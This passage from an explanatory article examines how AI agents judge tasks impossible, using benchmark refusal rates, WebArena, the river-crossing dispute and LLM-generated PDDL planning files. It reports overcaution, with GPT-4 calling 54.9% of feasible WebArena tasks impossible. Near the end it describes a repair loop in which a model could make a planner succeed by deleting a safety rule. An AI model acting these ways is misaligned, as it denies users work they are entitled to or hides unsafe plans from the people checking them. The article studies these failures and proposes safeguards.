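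Building the tasks also involved inferring "none exists" from "not found". Three models found no solution without a certain tool, but one may still exist. Human reviewers checked a sample of 283 tasks and confirmed that just over 94% were impossible. An agent that keeps trying may be right in the remaining 6% or so, which could account for up to a quarter of GPT-5.5's apparent errors.

#### What makes the task impossible

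The reason for the impossibility matters a great deal. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, made 400 unsolvable cases of four kinds and counted how often each of 12 models refused to plan. These are the refusal rates of four of them:

| Model | Contradictory constraints | Missing information | Missing tool | Missing image or video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% |
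| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 43% | 65% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72% | 11% | 7% | 64% |

Models were fairly good at noticing contradictions, which appear in the request, but worse at noticing that something was missing. Gemini 3 Pro recognised two thirds of the contradictions but only 16% of the cases with missing images, so a single recognition rate would not describe a model adequately.

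An agent should also distinguish missing information from an unachievable goal. If a user asks for a delivery without naming the room, a plan may well exist, so the agent should ask which room instead of reporting that the delivery is impossible.

Sun and colleagues also partly checked for the opposite error. In 300 other cases, a tool returned an error but a substitute was available, and no model refused to act in more than 2% of them. Refusing to take the next step isn't quite the same as claiming that the whole task is impossible, but the result suggests that these models seldom give up too early.

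#### Agents that operate a computer

Developers can give computer-use agents, which work through a screen, mouse and keyboard, a way to declare a task impossible. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) prompts Claude Sonnet 4.6 to print "[INFEASIBLE]" if it meets a fundamental barrier, and the test program then ends the run. The marker records the agent's verdict but no evidence for it.

*Just Do It!?* (2025) describes an agent that failed to recognize that its goal was unachievable. A user asked the agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, for a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago. No such video can exist because YouTube dates from 2005, but the agent sorted the videos by date and kept scrolling, which could never have settled whether the video existed.

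The best-known example of the opposite error comes from WebArena, a collection of 812 tasks on working copies of websites that Zhou, Xu and colleagues presented in 2023. When their prompt told GPT-4 that it could stop if a task was unachievable, the model called 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. Removing that hint raised its success rate on feasible tasks from 8.6% to 13.0%, but lowered the share of the 36 impossible tasks it recognised from 78% to 44%.

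Later results show that permission to answer "impossible" doesn't always have this effect. Every method in the 50-task experiment allowed that answer, and the models gave it wrongly once in 1,440 runs. One possible explanation is that the task descriptions in that experiment contained all the relevant information, while an agent on a website sees one page at a time and may assume that something missing from the page is missing from the whole site. The false claims by o1-preview on tasks with scrambled names fit the same pattern, since the model also had trouble making sense of those tasks. But nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the studies also used different models and prompts.

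### The river-crossing dispute

People who test language models can overlook an impossibility too. *The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Apple researchers in June 2025, reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses once puzzles pass a certain size. One of the four puzzles was a river crossing. Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some of the larger crossings the models failed were impossible to solve.

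In the puzzle, N actors and their N agents have to cross a river. An actor may not be on a bank with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat holds three people in the larger puzzles. A short argument proves that Lawsen's objection is correct for six or more pairs.

On any bank with at least one agent, every actor needs their own agent, so there are at most as many actors as agents. If there are agents on both banks, this is true of both, and since the totals are equal, each bank must have exactly as many actors as agents. The rest follows from the size of the boat:

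1. All agents start on the first bank. The boat can take at most three of them, so at least N − 3 stay behind.
2. Someone has to bring the boat back. To keep the numbers equal, either one actor and one agent return, or all the agents who crossed come back. At least N − 2 agents are then on the first bank.
3. The next boat can take one actor and one agent, which again leaves at least N − 3 agents behind. Otherwise it must take all the remaining agents at once, which requires N − 2 ≤ 3.

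With six or more pairs, the last agents can never leave the first bank. The states this argument allows form an inductive set. A complete search would also have revealed this for six pairs, because twelve people and a boat, each on one of two banks, have only 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements.

A test that accepts only a valid list of crossings marks every answer to an unsolvable puzzle wrong, including a correct proof that it has no solution, so those results don't measure a model's ability to reason. But the Apple researchers reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 crossings. Lawsen's point invalidates the results for the largest puzzles without explaining the failures on small ones.

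### When a language model writes the planning task

A language model can also write the PDDL file and leave the search to a classical planner, as in L2P or in LLM+P, an early system that Liu and colleagues described in 2023. The planner can then support the answer "unsolvable" with an exhausted search or a certificate, but this proves only that the problem in the model's file has no plan.

In variant 3, the model can make the same mistakes as a human modeller, such as leaving out the doorway between A and D. It might also turn "take the parcel from A to C" into a goal that requires the parcel to be in both rooms at once. In either case, the planner would report that a possible delivery is impossible. If the model instead leaves out the rule about B in variant 2, the planner returns a plan that is valid for the file but carries the parcel through the forbidden room.

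*Planetarium* (Zuo et al., 2024) measures how often language models make mistakes when translating task descriptions into PDDL, by comparing their files with correct ones. About 96% of GPT-4o's files were readable as PDDL and 94% had a plan, but only 25% described the task correctly. A faulty file was therefore far more likely to have a plan for the wrong task than to have no plan. Newer models may translate much better than GPT-4o.

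If most requests are possible, even a small share of files that are unsolvable by mistake matters. Suppose 95% of requests have a plan, and the model mistakenly writes an unsolvable file for 2% of those. If the files for impossible requests are all correct and the planner proves every unsolvable file unsolvable, about 28% of its proofs concern requests that have a plan. A certificate would not lower that figure, because all these proofs are valid.

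As with a hand-written task, a short reason for the claimed impossibility, stated in terms of the original request, can expose the error. A second model can also write its own file from the same request. If that file has a plan, a person can check the plan against the building, and if the plan works, the claim is false.

It is riskier to use an automatic repair loop that sends every "unsolvable" result back to the model and asks for a corrected file until the planner succeeds. The loop will fix some real translation errors. But in variant 2, the file is correct and the delivery is impossible, so the model can satisfy the request only by changing the task, and deleting the rule about B is one of the easiest ways to do so. To prevent this, the program should keep the safety constraints in a part of the file that the model can't edit, and should accept a new doorway only if the user confirms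 that it exists.
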